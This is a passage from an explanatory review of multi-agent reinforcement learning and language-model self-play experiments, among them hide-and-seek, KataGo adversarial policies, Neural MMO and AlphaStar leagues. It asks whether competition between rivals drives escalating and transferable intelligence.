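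*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) was a less successful attempt that used flying agents. Seekers learned to chase and hiders learned to block doors and windows, but the hiders were rewarded for each opening they closed and practised on increasingly difficult levels. Without the levels, the hiders only learned to run away. This is weak evidence for an autocurriculum, because the designers supplied much of the curriculum.

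In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the game to run much faster, using a graphics processor. On one desktop computer, their version simulates 1.9 million time steps per second, compared with about 6,900 for OpenAI's code. At those speeds, the 32 billion steps that led to the fourth stage would take under five hours to simulate instead of 53 days, not counting the time needed to run and train the networks.

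*AgentGarten* (2026), the most recent version, replaces untrained networks with a general-purpose AI model that starts with broad knowledge of the world. One hider prepares the arena, and then one seeker searches it. Each sees only video images, acts by writing short programs, and adds to a file of written lessons after every round of five games. Hiders were building shelters by round 4, and seekers were using ramps by round 10.

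As *AgentGarten* acknowledges, these figures are not comparable with the millions of games in 2019, because the model already knew about ramps and walls and only had to learn to use them in this world. It's also unclear how much the rivalry contributed, because the same method of practising and taking notes improved performance on tasks without an opponent, such as herding sheep into a pen. *AgentGarten* doesn't report the later stages, in which hiders lock up the ramps and boxes. None of these projects continued the sequence beyond six stages.

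### Competition or curiosity?

Agents might have learned to use the objects without any rivals, simply by exploring. To check this, Baker and colleagues trained other agents in the same world with a reward for novelty. An agent that reached state *s* received

*r* = 0.1 / √*N*(*s*)

where *N*(*s*) is the number of times that state had already come up. Rare states were therefore worth more than familiar ones.

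When agents were rewarded for reaching novel states, their behavior depended on what counted as a state. If it included only the positions of the boxes, the agents moved the boxes a lot, though without any obvious purpose. If it included everything a hide-and-seek player observes, they moved the boxes much less. A more sophisticated novelty reward did only slightly better. The designer had to specify what was interesting, whereas in hide-and-seek, competition with opponents gave the agents a reason to move certain objects.

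More recent work weakens the case that agents need competition to learn to build and use tools. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), agents received a reward for increasing their control over what happens next. In the survival game Crafter, they gathered materials, made tools and built houses, partly as a defence against enemies that are part of the game and do not learn. Curiosity about rare states may have been a poor alternative to compare with competition.

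Neither experiment isolates the effect of a rival that learns. Researchers could do so by training hiders against seekers that never learn to do more than chase, and checking whether the hiders still learn to lock the ramps. The hypothesis predicts that they would not.

### What kind of cleverness?

The hide-and-seek agents learned mostly about boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders do their most elaborate work in the preparation phase, while the seekers can't move. A hider that locks every ramp is protected from any seeker that might use one, so it doesn't need to predict what a particular seeker will do. The agents also all run the same policy, so they have no distinct individuals to tell apart, unlike the primates in Byrne's account.

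In one variant of the game, seekers earned rewards by collecting food, and hiders had to protect it. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while a third kept its distance, then brought a box to close the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. The hiders coordinated well, but they treated their rivals like any other movable object.

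Hiding requires some sensitivity to what others can see. In *Visual hide and seek* (2019), Chen, Song and colleagues trained an agent to escape from a predator using only its own view of the surroundings, and found signs that it had learned to predict whether the predator could see it. This doesn't necessarily involve theory of mind, since the agent may just have learned which positions behind obstacles tend to be safe.

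Contests between simulated bodies had already produced behaviour aimed more directly at an opponent. In Sims's simulations, pairs of creatures competed for control of a cube, and both their bodies and their control systems evolved. Some pinned down their opponent or pushed it away from the cube. In some runs the lead switched between the two sides several times, but most creatures behaved much the same whatever their opponent did.

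In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to wrestle, block each other and take penalty kicks. One wrestler learned to step aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged. A kicker learned to move quickly left and right near the ball, and the goalkeeper learned to respond. Unlike locking a ramp, these actions work only because the opponent reacts. It remains unclear whether a feint, or hiding itself, counts as deception in the primatologists' sense.

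As in hide-and-seek, competition alone was not enough. A humanoid that can't stand will almost never win by luck, so for the first 10–15% of training, Bansal and colleagues also rewarded basic skills such as standing and moving forward.

Performance also depended on which opponents the agents trained against. Humanoid wrestlers that trained only against the latest version of their opponent won 25% of their games against wrestlers trained in other ways, while those that faced versions from the whole second half of the training history won 63%. Agents trained for a long time against a single opponent did well against it but poorly against unfamiliar ones. Their adaptation to that opponent need not mean that they could recognise it or predict what it would do next.

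Some of the wrestlers' skill was purely physical. When Bansal and colleagues removed the opponent and applied a simulated wind, a wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 time steps out of 500, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. In the strongest wind, the wrestler lasted 123 steps and the walker 95. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of competition, since wrestling involves resisting pushes and walking does not. An agent that had practised alone against random shoves might have done just as well.

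## Does competition keep raising ability, or does it go in circles?

In hide-and-seek, each new strategy was a response to the one before, but this doesn't prove that the agents were becoming more capable. The Machiavellian hypothesis predicts escalation, in which agents get better against old rivals as well as new ones. The alternative is "Red Queen cycling", in which agents keep changing strategy with no lasting gain in ability. The name refers to the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is.

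In experiments, agents that have to beat many past opponents at once usually improve, while agents that only have to beat the latest one often go in circles. But even agents that have improved for a very long time can have weaknesses that a new opponent exploits.

### How to tell the difference

An agent's results against its current rivals show almost nothing about its progress, because the rivals are changing too. A better test is to save copies of the agents during training and make the latest ones play the earliest. Adding opponents the agents never met in training improves the test further.

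Competition can go in circles in a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, X, that beats the other three. A learner facing a rival that always plays rock switches to paper. If it then has to beat paper, it can switch to scissors, and after that back to rock. X would have won every time, but the learner may never try it because another option also won each time. The learner beats its latest rival at every step, which looks like constant success, but when it plays scissors, it would lose to the rock player it started with.

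Now suppose that the learner has to beat a group containing one player of each type. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the results are:

| Learner plays | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| X | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

Only X beats the group, so the learner has to find it. This is because the opponents play differently, not because there are several of them, since paper would be enough against three rock players.

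### Games shaped like spinning tops

Real games have far more strategies than this. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest that the games people enjoy nevertheless share a structure. If all of a game's strategies are arranged by strength, with the best at the top, the width at each height represents the amount of intransitivity, the rock-paper-scissors pattern in which A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C.

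There are few ways to play extremely well. There are also few ways to lose to everyone, because a player has to be trying to lose to do that. Between these extremes, many styles of play each beat some others and lose to the rest, and a learner could spend a long time circling among them.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that these cycles can be very long. They call a game *n*-bit communicative if each player can send the other *n* bits of information through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Their Theorem 1 states that for any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down), such a game contains a set of strategies with that pattern, including a single cycle through all of them.

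The proof constructs the strategies. Take *n* = 2, which allows four strategies:

1. Each strategy has a number from 1 to 4 and begins with moves that encode it.
2. All four contain the same table of results, in which 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, 4 beats 3, and 1 beats 4.
3. Once both players have decoded each other's numbers, they look up the result in the table, and the one that is supposed to lose does so on purpose.

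In tic-tac-toe, a player's moves can convey 5.58 bits of information while the outcome is still open, which is enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues have each player fill 180 points on their own half of the board in any order. That order can encode at least 1,000 bits, and either player can still resign afterwards, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

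The strategies in the proof, however, are bad at Go and lose by design, and Czarnecki and colleagues admit that people are unlikely to play this way. The theorem shows that a game can contain a gigantic cycle, but not that a learner trying to win will get caught in one. It does rule out training agents by letting them work through all the cycles until none are left.

### How many opponents are enough?

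In the simplest version of the spinning top, strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose a learner remembers a fixed number of strategies and keeps replacing one of them with a new strategy that beats them all. It is certain to keep reaching higher layers if it can remember as many strategies as the widest layer contains. Once it is past that layer, it needs to remember fewer.

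Real games are messier than this example, so Czarnecki and colleagues also define Nash clusters. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium is a mix of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. The strategies in the whole game's equilibrium form the top cluster. Removing them and finding the equilibrium of the remaining strategies gives the next cluster, and so on. In the example above, X is the top cluster, and rock, paper and scissors together form the next.

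Theorem 3 shows why it helps to train against a whole cluster. If the training group includes every member of a cluster, any new strategy that beats everyone in the group must belong to a higher cluster. This is because the cluster's equilibrium mixture at least breaks even against every strategy in the same cluster or below, so none of those strategies can beat every member of the cluster. A group that covers only part of the cluster doesn't guarantee this, just as three rock players did not force the learner to find X.

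However, the theorem does not help anyone find the better strategy. Designers also can't easily tell how many opponents they need, because measuring the layers would mean working through every way the game could go.

Czarnecki and colleagues used small games to test the effect of population size, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each game, they assembled about 1,000 players, mostly search programs that looked ahead by different amounts. Some tried to lose. The simulated learner started with a group of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a player that beat the group on average. When several players qualified, it chose the weakest, which made progress as hard as possible.

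Small groups went in circles in all of these games. Larger groups became stronger before they got stuck in a cycle. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, training reached the best strategies in almost every experiment.

Two artificial games behaved quite differently. In the Elo game, each player has a rating and the higher-rated player is always the favourite, much as in Gavrilets and Vose's mating model. A group containing only the latest player is enough for ability to keep rising, because any player that beats it also beats all the earlier ones.

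In the Disc game, each strategy is a point in a circle. If two players choose (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂), the payoff to player 1 is

*y*₁*x*₂ − *x*₁*y*₂

The point at the centre always draws. Every other point beats those less than half a turn clockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn anticlockwise. No point beats all the others, so training went in circles whatever the population size. More rivals can force a learner to find a better strategy only if the game contains one.

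These experiments show how the structure of a game limits progress, but they involve no neural networks. The simulated learner picked from a list of ready-made players, whereas a real learner has to discover a better strategy and learn to carry it out. Bansal and colleagues' simulated wrestlers are useful supporting evidence because they had to learn their strategies, and they did better after training against a long history of opponents.

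### Escalation in Core War

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) looked for both escalation and cycling in Core War, a much richer game from 1984. Players write short programs called warriors that fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction at a time. The last warrior running wins. A warrior can attack by writing a fatal instruction where an opponent is about to execute it. It can also copy itself around the memory, or search for enemies before attacking.

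Each run began with a warrior written by a person. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then wrote and modified new warriors to find one that could beat the original. The goal in every later round was to find a warrior that did as well as possible in a battle against all the previous winners, which never changed. The search kept the best warrior of each of many behavioural types so that an early success didn't crowd out alternatives. The language model supplied the mutations but did not learn from the battles, so the process was closer to evolution than to reinforcement learning.

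For comparison, Kumar and colleagues ran single rounds against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the resulting programs beat or drew with 96% of the warriors, but the average program beat or drew with only 28%, because most had learned to defeat one particular opponent.

The full experiment had 96 runs, apparently of 20 rounds each. Kumar and colleagues measured each winner's generality, the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or drew with one-on-one. Average generality rose over the rounds, even though the search had not used these opponents to choose the winners. One of the better warriors beat 80% of the human-written ones. This is good evidence of escalation, though some of the improvement may come from longer searching, since each round started from the earlier winners.

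Kumar and colleagues also varied how many past winners a new warrior had to face. Increasing the number from one to ten reduced cycles, in which three warriors beat each other in a circle, by 77%. Yet generality increased even when the only opponent was the latest winner, so a series of agents can improve overall while some of its members still beat each other in circles. However, the runs with a single opponent still kept some information from the past, because the search could reuse the code of all earlier winners.

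Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in how well they did against each human-written opponent, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. It was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. Within a run, behaviour also changed less and less from round to round. One reason is that each new winner makes up a smaller share of the opposition, so the problem changes more slowly.

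### How to beat a superhuman Go program

An agent can win against almost everyone and still lose to a player that is much worse. KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a copy of KataGo that could not adapt. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

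The attacker beats KataGo, but it is not a good Go player. Amateurs can beat it, and KataGo beats amateurs.

To win, the attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. Looking further ahead helps KataGo only to a point. When it examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy. A Go expert on the team used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

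Wang and colleagues see a conflict with the spinning top model, in which intransitivity should be fading by the time a program plays as well as KataGo. The result does not contradict the mathematics, because an individual strategy from a low Nash cluster can beat one from a high cluster. KataGo may also be much further from perfect play than its record against humans suggests. But the result shows that a program can be better than every human and still be vulnerable to a rock-paper-scissors pattern.

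KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions typical of the attack, and the improved program stopped losing to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against it. One attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version with an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. That trick worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead. A larger version of the ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

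Tseng and colleagues also ran an arms race. In each of nine rounds, they trained a defender against the latest attacker, then an attacker against the new defender. Each defender beat all the earlier attackers as long as it could search a little way ahead, and the attackers generally beat earlier defenders too. Measured against earlier opponents, both sides had improved.

The last attacker still beat the final defender in 42% of games, even when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The arms race had therefore made attacks harder but had not prevented them.

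Almost all the successful attacks involved a ring of stones. The variations look much alike to a human player, and an amateur can learn to defend against them from a simple explanation. The defenders learned to stop the attacks they had already faced but did not learn the general idea behind them. This fits poorly with Humphrey's ratchet, in which outwitting clever companions was supposed to produce a more general intelligence.

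Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly to blame. A network with a different architecture was also vulnerable, so the original design was not the cause. In self-play, an agent meets only an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way, which may discourage exploration. If neither copy recognises that a ring of stones is in danger, neither will learn to exploit it. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require training a Go program against more varied opponents and showing that the weakness disappears.

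### Do zero-sum contests run out of novelty?

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue more broadly that two-player zero-sum games cannot keep producing new abilities. Agents keep learning only if they keep having new experiences. But as players improve, they approach the narrow tip of the spinning top, where only a few strategies are worth playing and these beat each other in a cycle, so opponents no longer present new problems. On this view, lasting innovation requires games in which agents can also gain by forming relationships and learning from each other.

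The argument is right about what happens near the tip, but a game may be so large that no player gets there. KataGo's self-play training left a weakness uncorrected even though Go contains many ways to exploit it, so the training stopped producing useful new challenges long before the game ran out of them.

The tip is not always narrow, either. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides units among several fields and tries to outnumber the opponent on as many fields as possible. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the clusters in this game get larger as players get stronger, because good players have to mix more strategies to stay unpredictable. A learner may not gain anything new from the extra variety, since many of the strategies are rearrangements of each other.

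Recent experiments with language models give the argument some support. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Self-play kept improving the models' reasoning over 400 training steps, while training against a fixed opponent failed because the models learned to exploit its habits. But self-play also needed a correction for the fact that some roles are easier to win from than others. Without it, the models began leaving their written reasoning blank after about 200 steps.

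These games are also small. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the supply of new games limits this kind of training. They had a language model write 26 more games and produced hundreds of variants. A small model learned to imitate a larger one playing these games, which raised its average score on reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9. The benefit grew with the number of game types.

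This supports the claim that agents eventually stop learning anything new from an individual contest. However, every game in the collection is a two-player zero-sum game, so agents don't necessarily need a different kind of game to find something new. The novelty came from the model that wrote the games, not from competition between the players. Self-play also accounted for only a small part of the improvement.

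Stagnation also occurs outside zero-sum games. In another form of self-play, a language model sets problems for itself and learns to solve them, and the roles of setter and solver are not strictly opposed. *R-Diverse* (2026) notes that this training often collapses after early gains. If the system checks for variety only within the current batch of problems, it can keep returning to earlier types. Similarly, the rock-paper-scissors learner goes in circles because it has to beat only its latest rival.

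The models' output also tends to become less varied as training continues. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that this happened more slowly when the problem-setter stopped learning, probably because the model was then under less pressure to settle into one way of answering. According to a survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), models that hold long conversations with themselves also drift towards similar endings, whatever the topic.

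Better rewards may not solve this. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared ways of rewarding the model with ways of filtering the problems it set. A strict filter kept training stable with every reward they tried, including one that only measured whether the model's answers agreed with each other. Without the filter, none of the rewards kept training stable.

Competition can stop producing new challenges, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue, but they put too much of the blame on zero-sum games. Two learners can also get stuck in other kinds of games, especially when both are copies of one model and have the same blind spots. Designers can introduce new challenges by adding games, as Li and colleagues did, or by varying the opponents, as DeepMind did when it used a league of specialised rivals to train agents for the video game StarCraft II.

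## Do more numerous and more varied opponents make agents more capable?

Larger populations have usually produced more capable agents, as the Machiavellian hypothesis predicts. But researchers have defined "larger population" differently, and few have ruled out other explanations for the improvement. Extra rivals seem to help when they stop an easy strategy from working or expose a particular weakness, while adding more opponents of the same kind often improves agents little.

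### Headcount, policies and variety

A population can be large in headcount, meaning that it contains many agents at once, or in the number of distinct policies it contains. These policies can also be more or less varied. For example, a hundred agents that all run the same policy have no variety, while an agent that plays a two-player game against hundreds of different opponents meets a lot of variety but faces only one opponent at a time.

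Every primate has its own brain, so a group has as many policies as members. Group size, the usual measure of social pressure, therefore counts both, but it is a much weaker measure of variety. A large group of relatives with shared interests may be easier to deal with than a small group of unrelated rivals, which could be why group size matters for magpies but not for babblers. Byrne's point about knowing companions as individuals also depends on variety, because telling companions apart is of little use if they all behave alike.

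### A world with too little food

In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built a simulated world modelled on online role-playing games. Each agent starts with 32 units each of food and water and uses one of each per time step. If either runs out, the agent loses health and eventually dies. Water is unlimited, but once an agent has eaten the food on a forest tile, the tile has only a 2.5% chance per step of growing more. In some versions, agents can also attack each other to steal food and water. The only reward is +1 for every step an agent stays alive. A lone agent survives easily, but an agent with competitors has to search for food that they haven't eaten.

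The researchers trained populations capped at 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents. They couldn't compare survival times directly, because staying alive is harder among more competitors. Instead they merged the populations of two servers into one world, as online games do when they have too few players. Agents from the larger population consistently outlived those from the smaller one under different caps on the number of agents in the merged world.

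However, to save computing power, up to 16 agents shared each policy. The population of 16 therefore had one policy, while the population of 128 had eight. Because the number of agents and the number of policies rose together, we can't tell from the tournaments which of them mattered.

Extra practice is a less likely explanation because each policy trained on the same number of lifetimes, although some lifetimes were longer than others. Policies in larger populations also had less data for each network update, which should have put them at a disadvantage. This comparison is better controlled than the one in Gavrilets and Vose's mating model, where larger populations had more mutations.

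Suarez and colleagues then varied the number of agents and the number of policies separately on a single map. With more agents, the population explored more of the map, because agents spread out to avoid competition. With more policies, each one specialised in a different region. A single policy tended to learn one long route into the interior, while eight policies learned many shorter ones. An agent can't outcompete copies of itself, so each policy did best by finding an area with enough food for all its copies. Suarez, Du and colleagues report in *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) that this specialisation increased up to eight policies, but that 32 policies used up the available routes.

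This is specialisation rather than general skill. It may also weaken the Machiavellian dynamic, because the feedback loop requires rivals to keep meeting and these agents learned to avoid each other.

Exploration doesn't fully explain the tournament results either. When the maps varied, populations of every size explored well, yet the larger ones still won. Suarez and colleagues conclude that competition is "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", meaning that it makes agents learn more from a rich environment but can't make up for a poor one. They compare this to jungles having a greater variety of species than deserts. In hide-and-seek, the layout of the arena mattered at least as much as the number of rivals, which supports their view.

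### Crowds of copies

A later experiment came closer to isolating headcount. In *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) trained agents that shared one policy and could not fight, with limits of 4, 32 and 256 agents:

| Maximum agents in training | Average lifetime (steps) | Average distance explored (tiles) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 7.7 |
| 32 | 144 | 11.4 |
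| 256 | 227 | 15.4 |

Agents from the smallest population only looked for food near where they started, and they starved when the world became more crowded. But the researchers trained each population for one day rather than for a fixed amount of experience. A world with 256 agents produces far more observations per step than a world with four, all of which train the same network. The agents from the largest population had therefore probably trained on more experience, as well as faced more competition.

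Survival time can also be a misleading measure of ability. The researchers wrote two simple programs for comparison, one that only gathered food and one that gathered it in the same way but could also fight. In worlds full of their own copies, the gatherers survived for 252 steps and the fighters for 77. The fighters could do everything the gatherers could, but their neighbours were much more dangerous.

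More agents did not always lead to better results. In a world with room for 1,024 agents, those trained there survived for an average of 57 steps, while those brought in from a world with room for 256 survived for 73. The larger world had four times as many agents but 64 times the area, so it was much less crowded. Crowding may therefore matter more than the number of agents, although training in the larger world was also less stable.

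Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of crowding more cleanly. The name refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued that higher incomes made populations grow. In this method, a "species" is a set of individuals that share a policy, and they live on many copies of the same world, called islands. The share of a species on island *i* is

μ(*i*) = exp(*w*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ)

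After each game, the algorithm adjusts the weights *w* to increase

Σᵢ μ(*i*)(φᵢ − η log μ(*i*))

where φᵢ is the average reward on island *i*. More individuals then go to islands where their species did well. The term with η keeps some of them on the other islands. The total stays at 960, so a species can grow on one island only by shrinking elsewhere. Success leads to crowding, and a strategy that worked on a nearly empty island may stop working on a full one.

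In one game, the agents are young clams that can swim until they choose to settle. After that they can't move, and they earn a reward for filtering food. Settling immediately gives a decent reward. Much better feeding spots are more than ten steps away, but a clam loses reward at every step on the way there. Clams trained alone never learned to reach these spots, and clams given an added reward for curiosity reached them only occasionally.

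When many clams start close together, settling immediately works badly because clams whose shells touch can't feed. They have to spread out, and some reach better spots. Leibo and colleagues then tested the clams alone, and those trained in crowds still swam to the best places. This is strong evidence that competition taught them something lasting, since the clams trained alone had the same kind of network and the comparison accounted for the number of training updates.

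Most of the benefit seems to come from the number of agents itself. Clams trained in groups fixed at 32 also found the solution, though less reliably, and later forgot it. They all shared a policy, so they did not need varied rivals. But they also did not need to outwit anyone, because the other clams were mainly obstacles, and the agents learned to swim further.

In a second game, agents ate two types of shrub and earned more by sticking to one type. Each type also grew better when fewer shrubs of the other type were nearby, so specialists in different types helped each other. Leibo and colleagues kept the total number of individuals at 960 and compared one species with four. Together, the four species earned more than the single species because each could specialise. A single species would have had to learn, with one policy, both specialities and a rule for choosing between them. Having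 more policies was therefore an advantage even with the same number of individuals, but it led to a division of labour rather than more versatile individuals.

### A league of specialists

StarCraft II tests variety without crowds. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight, and neither can see everything the other is doing. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top human league in 2019. It began by imitating people in 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents with separate policies then trained for 44 days in a league that also included frozen copies of their earlier versions, almost 900 players in all. The agents had three roles:

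- Three main agents, one for each of the game's armies, played against themselves and past members of the league.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

An exploiter didn't need to be a good all-round player. The main exploiters regularly went back to the policy learned from human games and started again, which helped them find new attacks. The main agents, meanwhile, concentrated on their most difficult opponents. Agent A met past player B with a probability proportional to

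(1 − P(A beats B))ᵖ

If *p* is 2, for example, an opponent that beats A half the time plays A 25 times as often as one that beats A a tenth of the time.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the exploiters in a smaller experiment with one map and one type of army. They rated the main agents on the Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player:

| Members of the league | Rating of the main agents |
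|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 |

The exploiters clearly helped, but this comparison may overstate their value. The test opponents included league exploiters from the full training run, so agents that had practised against exploiters were better prepared. Adding exploiters also increased the number of agents learning and searching for strategies, and therefore the total computing power used.

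Variety was less useful when agents chose opponents without regard to difficulty. When agents played all past opponents equally often, they reached a rating of only 1,143, compared with 1,519 for ordinary self-play, because they wasted many games on players they already beat almost every time. However, self-play agents were more likely to forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves. Agents that combined self-play with games against difficult past opponents avoided this problem and reached 1,540.

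Much of the variety came from people. Agents with no human games to learn from reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer opponent. This fits Suarez and colleagues' view that competition magnifies an existing curriculum rather than supplying one.

The exploiters also beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million such cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents. Some members of a population can therefore keep improving while the others keep cycling. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* improved on the league by giving exploiters specific goals, which made them better at finding weaknesses.

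### Changing only who plays whom

The league experiments changed both the number of learners and the variety of opponents at once. In *Pick Your Battles*, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) avoided this by always training four agents and changing only which of them played each other.

They first showed why the choice of opponent should matter in some games but not in others. Suppose that the result depends only on the two players' ratings, as in Gavrilets and Vose's mating model. If player *v* has rating *f*(*v*), its result against *w* is σ(*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)), where σ is a function that rises with the difference. The best direction for *v* to change in is then

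σ′(*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)) ∇*f*(*v*)

In games where any change that helps against one opponent helps against all of them, the opponent affects only the size of the learning step, so variety adds nothing. In rock-paper-scissors, however, different opponents reward different changes in strategy, and training against a mixture can make these changes cancel out.

In simple games with this pattern, more diverse populations generally performed better, but the connection was much weaker in StarCraft II. The table shows the average win rate of each population's best agent against a fixed set of test opponents. The diversity score measures how differently the two most similar agents in the population chose their armies.

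| Who trained against whom | Win rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone against everyone | 47% | 39% |
| Three agents in a ring, and one against everyone | 46% | 29% |
| Each agent against itself | 44% | 0% |
| Strong agents against those they beat | 43% | 3% |
| All four agents in a ring | 30% | 12% |

The most diverse population won most often, but only by three percentage points over self-play, which had a diversity score of zero. The ring was more diverse than self-play but did much worse. Garnelo and colleagues conclude that diversity alone doesn't lead directly to better performance in StarCraft II. This is consistent with the theorem on cycling, which guarantees progress only when the opponents cover every strategy in a cluster, not just when they differ from each other.

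### Populations of language models

Training language models against each other raises a further problem, because the models often do more than compete. In *SPARTA ALIGNMENT*, Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025) had ten models compete in pairs to give the better answer to a prompt. The other eight scored the answers, and models that won more often had more influence as judges. After each round of 1,000 prompts, all ten models trained to prefer the winning answers.

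Jiang and colleagues varied the number of models and their diversity separately, and increasing either helped. They kept the number of prompts fixed, which is a useful control because a larger pool doesn't automatically get more duels. But each extra model is also an extra judge, so larger pools may have had more reliable feedback. The losers also learn from the winners' answers, which is closer to the copying in the cultural hypothesis than to outwitting a rival. The researchers also reported results for the best model in the pool, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a good one.

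*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) develops this method further by concentrating on the prompts most useful for training. It used eight rounds of 64 duels each. The best version of the new method beat the earlier method's average score by 7.4% in a pool of nine models, 2.1% in a pool of eight and 5.2% in a pool of four. These figures don't show whether larger pools produce better models, because each one compares two methods in the same pool and the pools contained different models.

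Training against varied opponents can make an agent less dependent on how one opponent plays. *MAGE* (2026) compared tic-tac-toe agents trained against one fixed opponent with agents trained against several. The agents trained against one opponent did slightly better against a weaker search program, but those trained against several learned to beat a stronger search program sooner.

The effect of opponents' strength is easy to confuse with the effect of their variety, because a varied group is more likely to include an opponent of about the right strength. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), agents improved more through self-play than against either weak or strong opponents. When the players were badly matched, the better one kept winning with the same few strategies, and there was less to learn. *GIFT* (2026) found that switching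 to a different opponent raised a small model's success rate at tic-tac-toe from 46% to 75% but had relatively little effect on its results in general tests. Better opponents may therefore make an agent better at the game without making it more capable overall.

The answer can also depend on who the test opponents are. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several ways of training agents for a card game, using 1.25 million games each time. Agents did best against outside opponents when they played at least half of their training games against fixed opponents, instead of mostly playing past copies of themselves. But when 20 agents from the different methods played each other, the three trained this way finished 16th, 17th and 20th.

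### What could explain the link with group size?

None of these experiments varies headcount, the number of policies and their variety independently while keeping each agent's experience the same. One could do so by training groups of 16 agents with one, four or 16 policies, then testing every agent alone and against strangers. If rivals matter because they are clever individuals, agents should gain more from 16 separate policies than from 16 copies of one. If rivals matter because they take up space and food, copies should work just as well, as they did for the clams.

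The same uncertainty affects the evidence from primates. Leibo and colleagues give three possible reasons why primates in larger groups tend to have bigger brains. One is crowding, which might mean that a primate needs a better brain to find the fruit that others have missed. The other two are cultural. A larger group has more elders to preserve useful knowledge and more members to combine ideas from different places. All three could operate together, and none requires animals to outwit each other.

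## Do abilities learned in competition carry over to other tasks?

KataGo plays Go better than any human, but it can't do anything else. The Machiavellian hypothesis can explain how people came to make complicated tools, learn languages and do mathematics only if the abilities that competition produces transfer to other tasks.

Agents that learned hide-and-seek from scratch showed only weak transfer to other tasks. Language models have become better at mathematics after playing simple games against themselves, but they had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. Similar improvements also occur without an opponent.

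### Testing the hide-and-seek agents

Baker and colleagues tested their trained agents on five new tasks in the same simulated world, comparing them with agents whose networks started out random and agents that had explored the world for a novelty reward. All the agents could train on four of the tasks. For the fifth, object counting, the researchers froze the network and trained only a small addition that read the answer from the network's memory.

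| Task | What the agent had to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind a wall, then say how many went each way | Slightly worse than novelty training |
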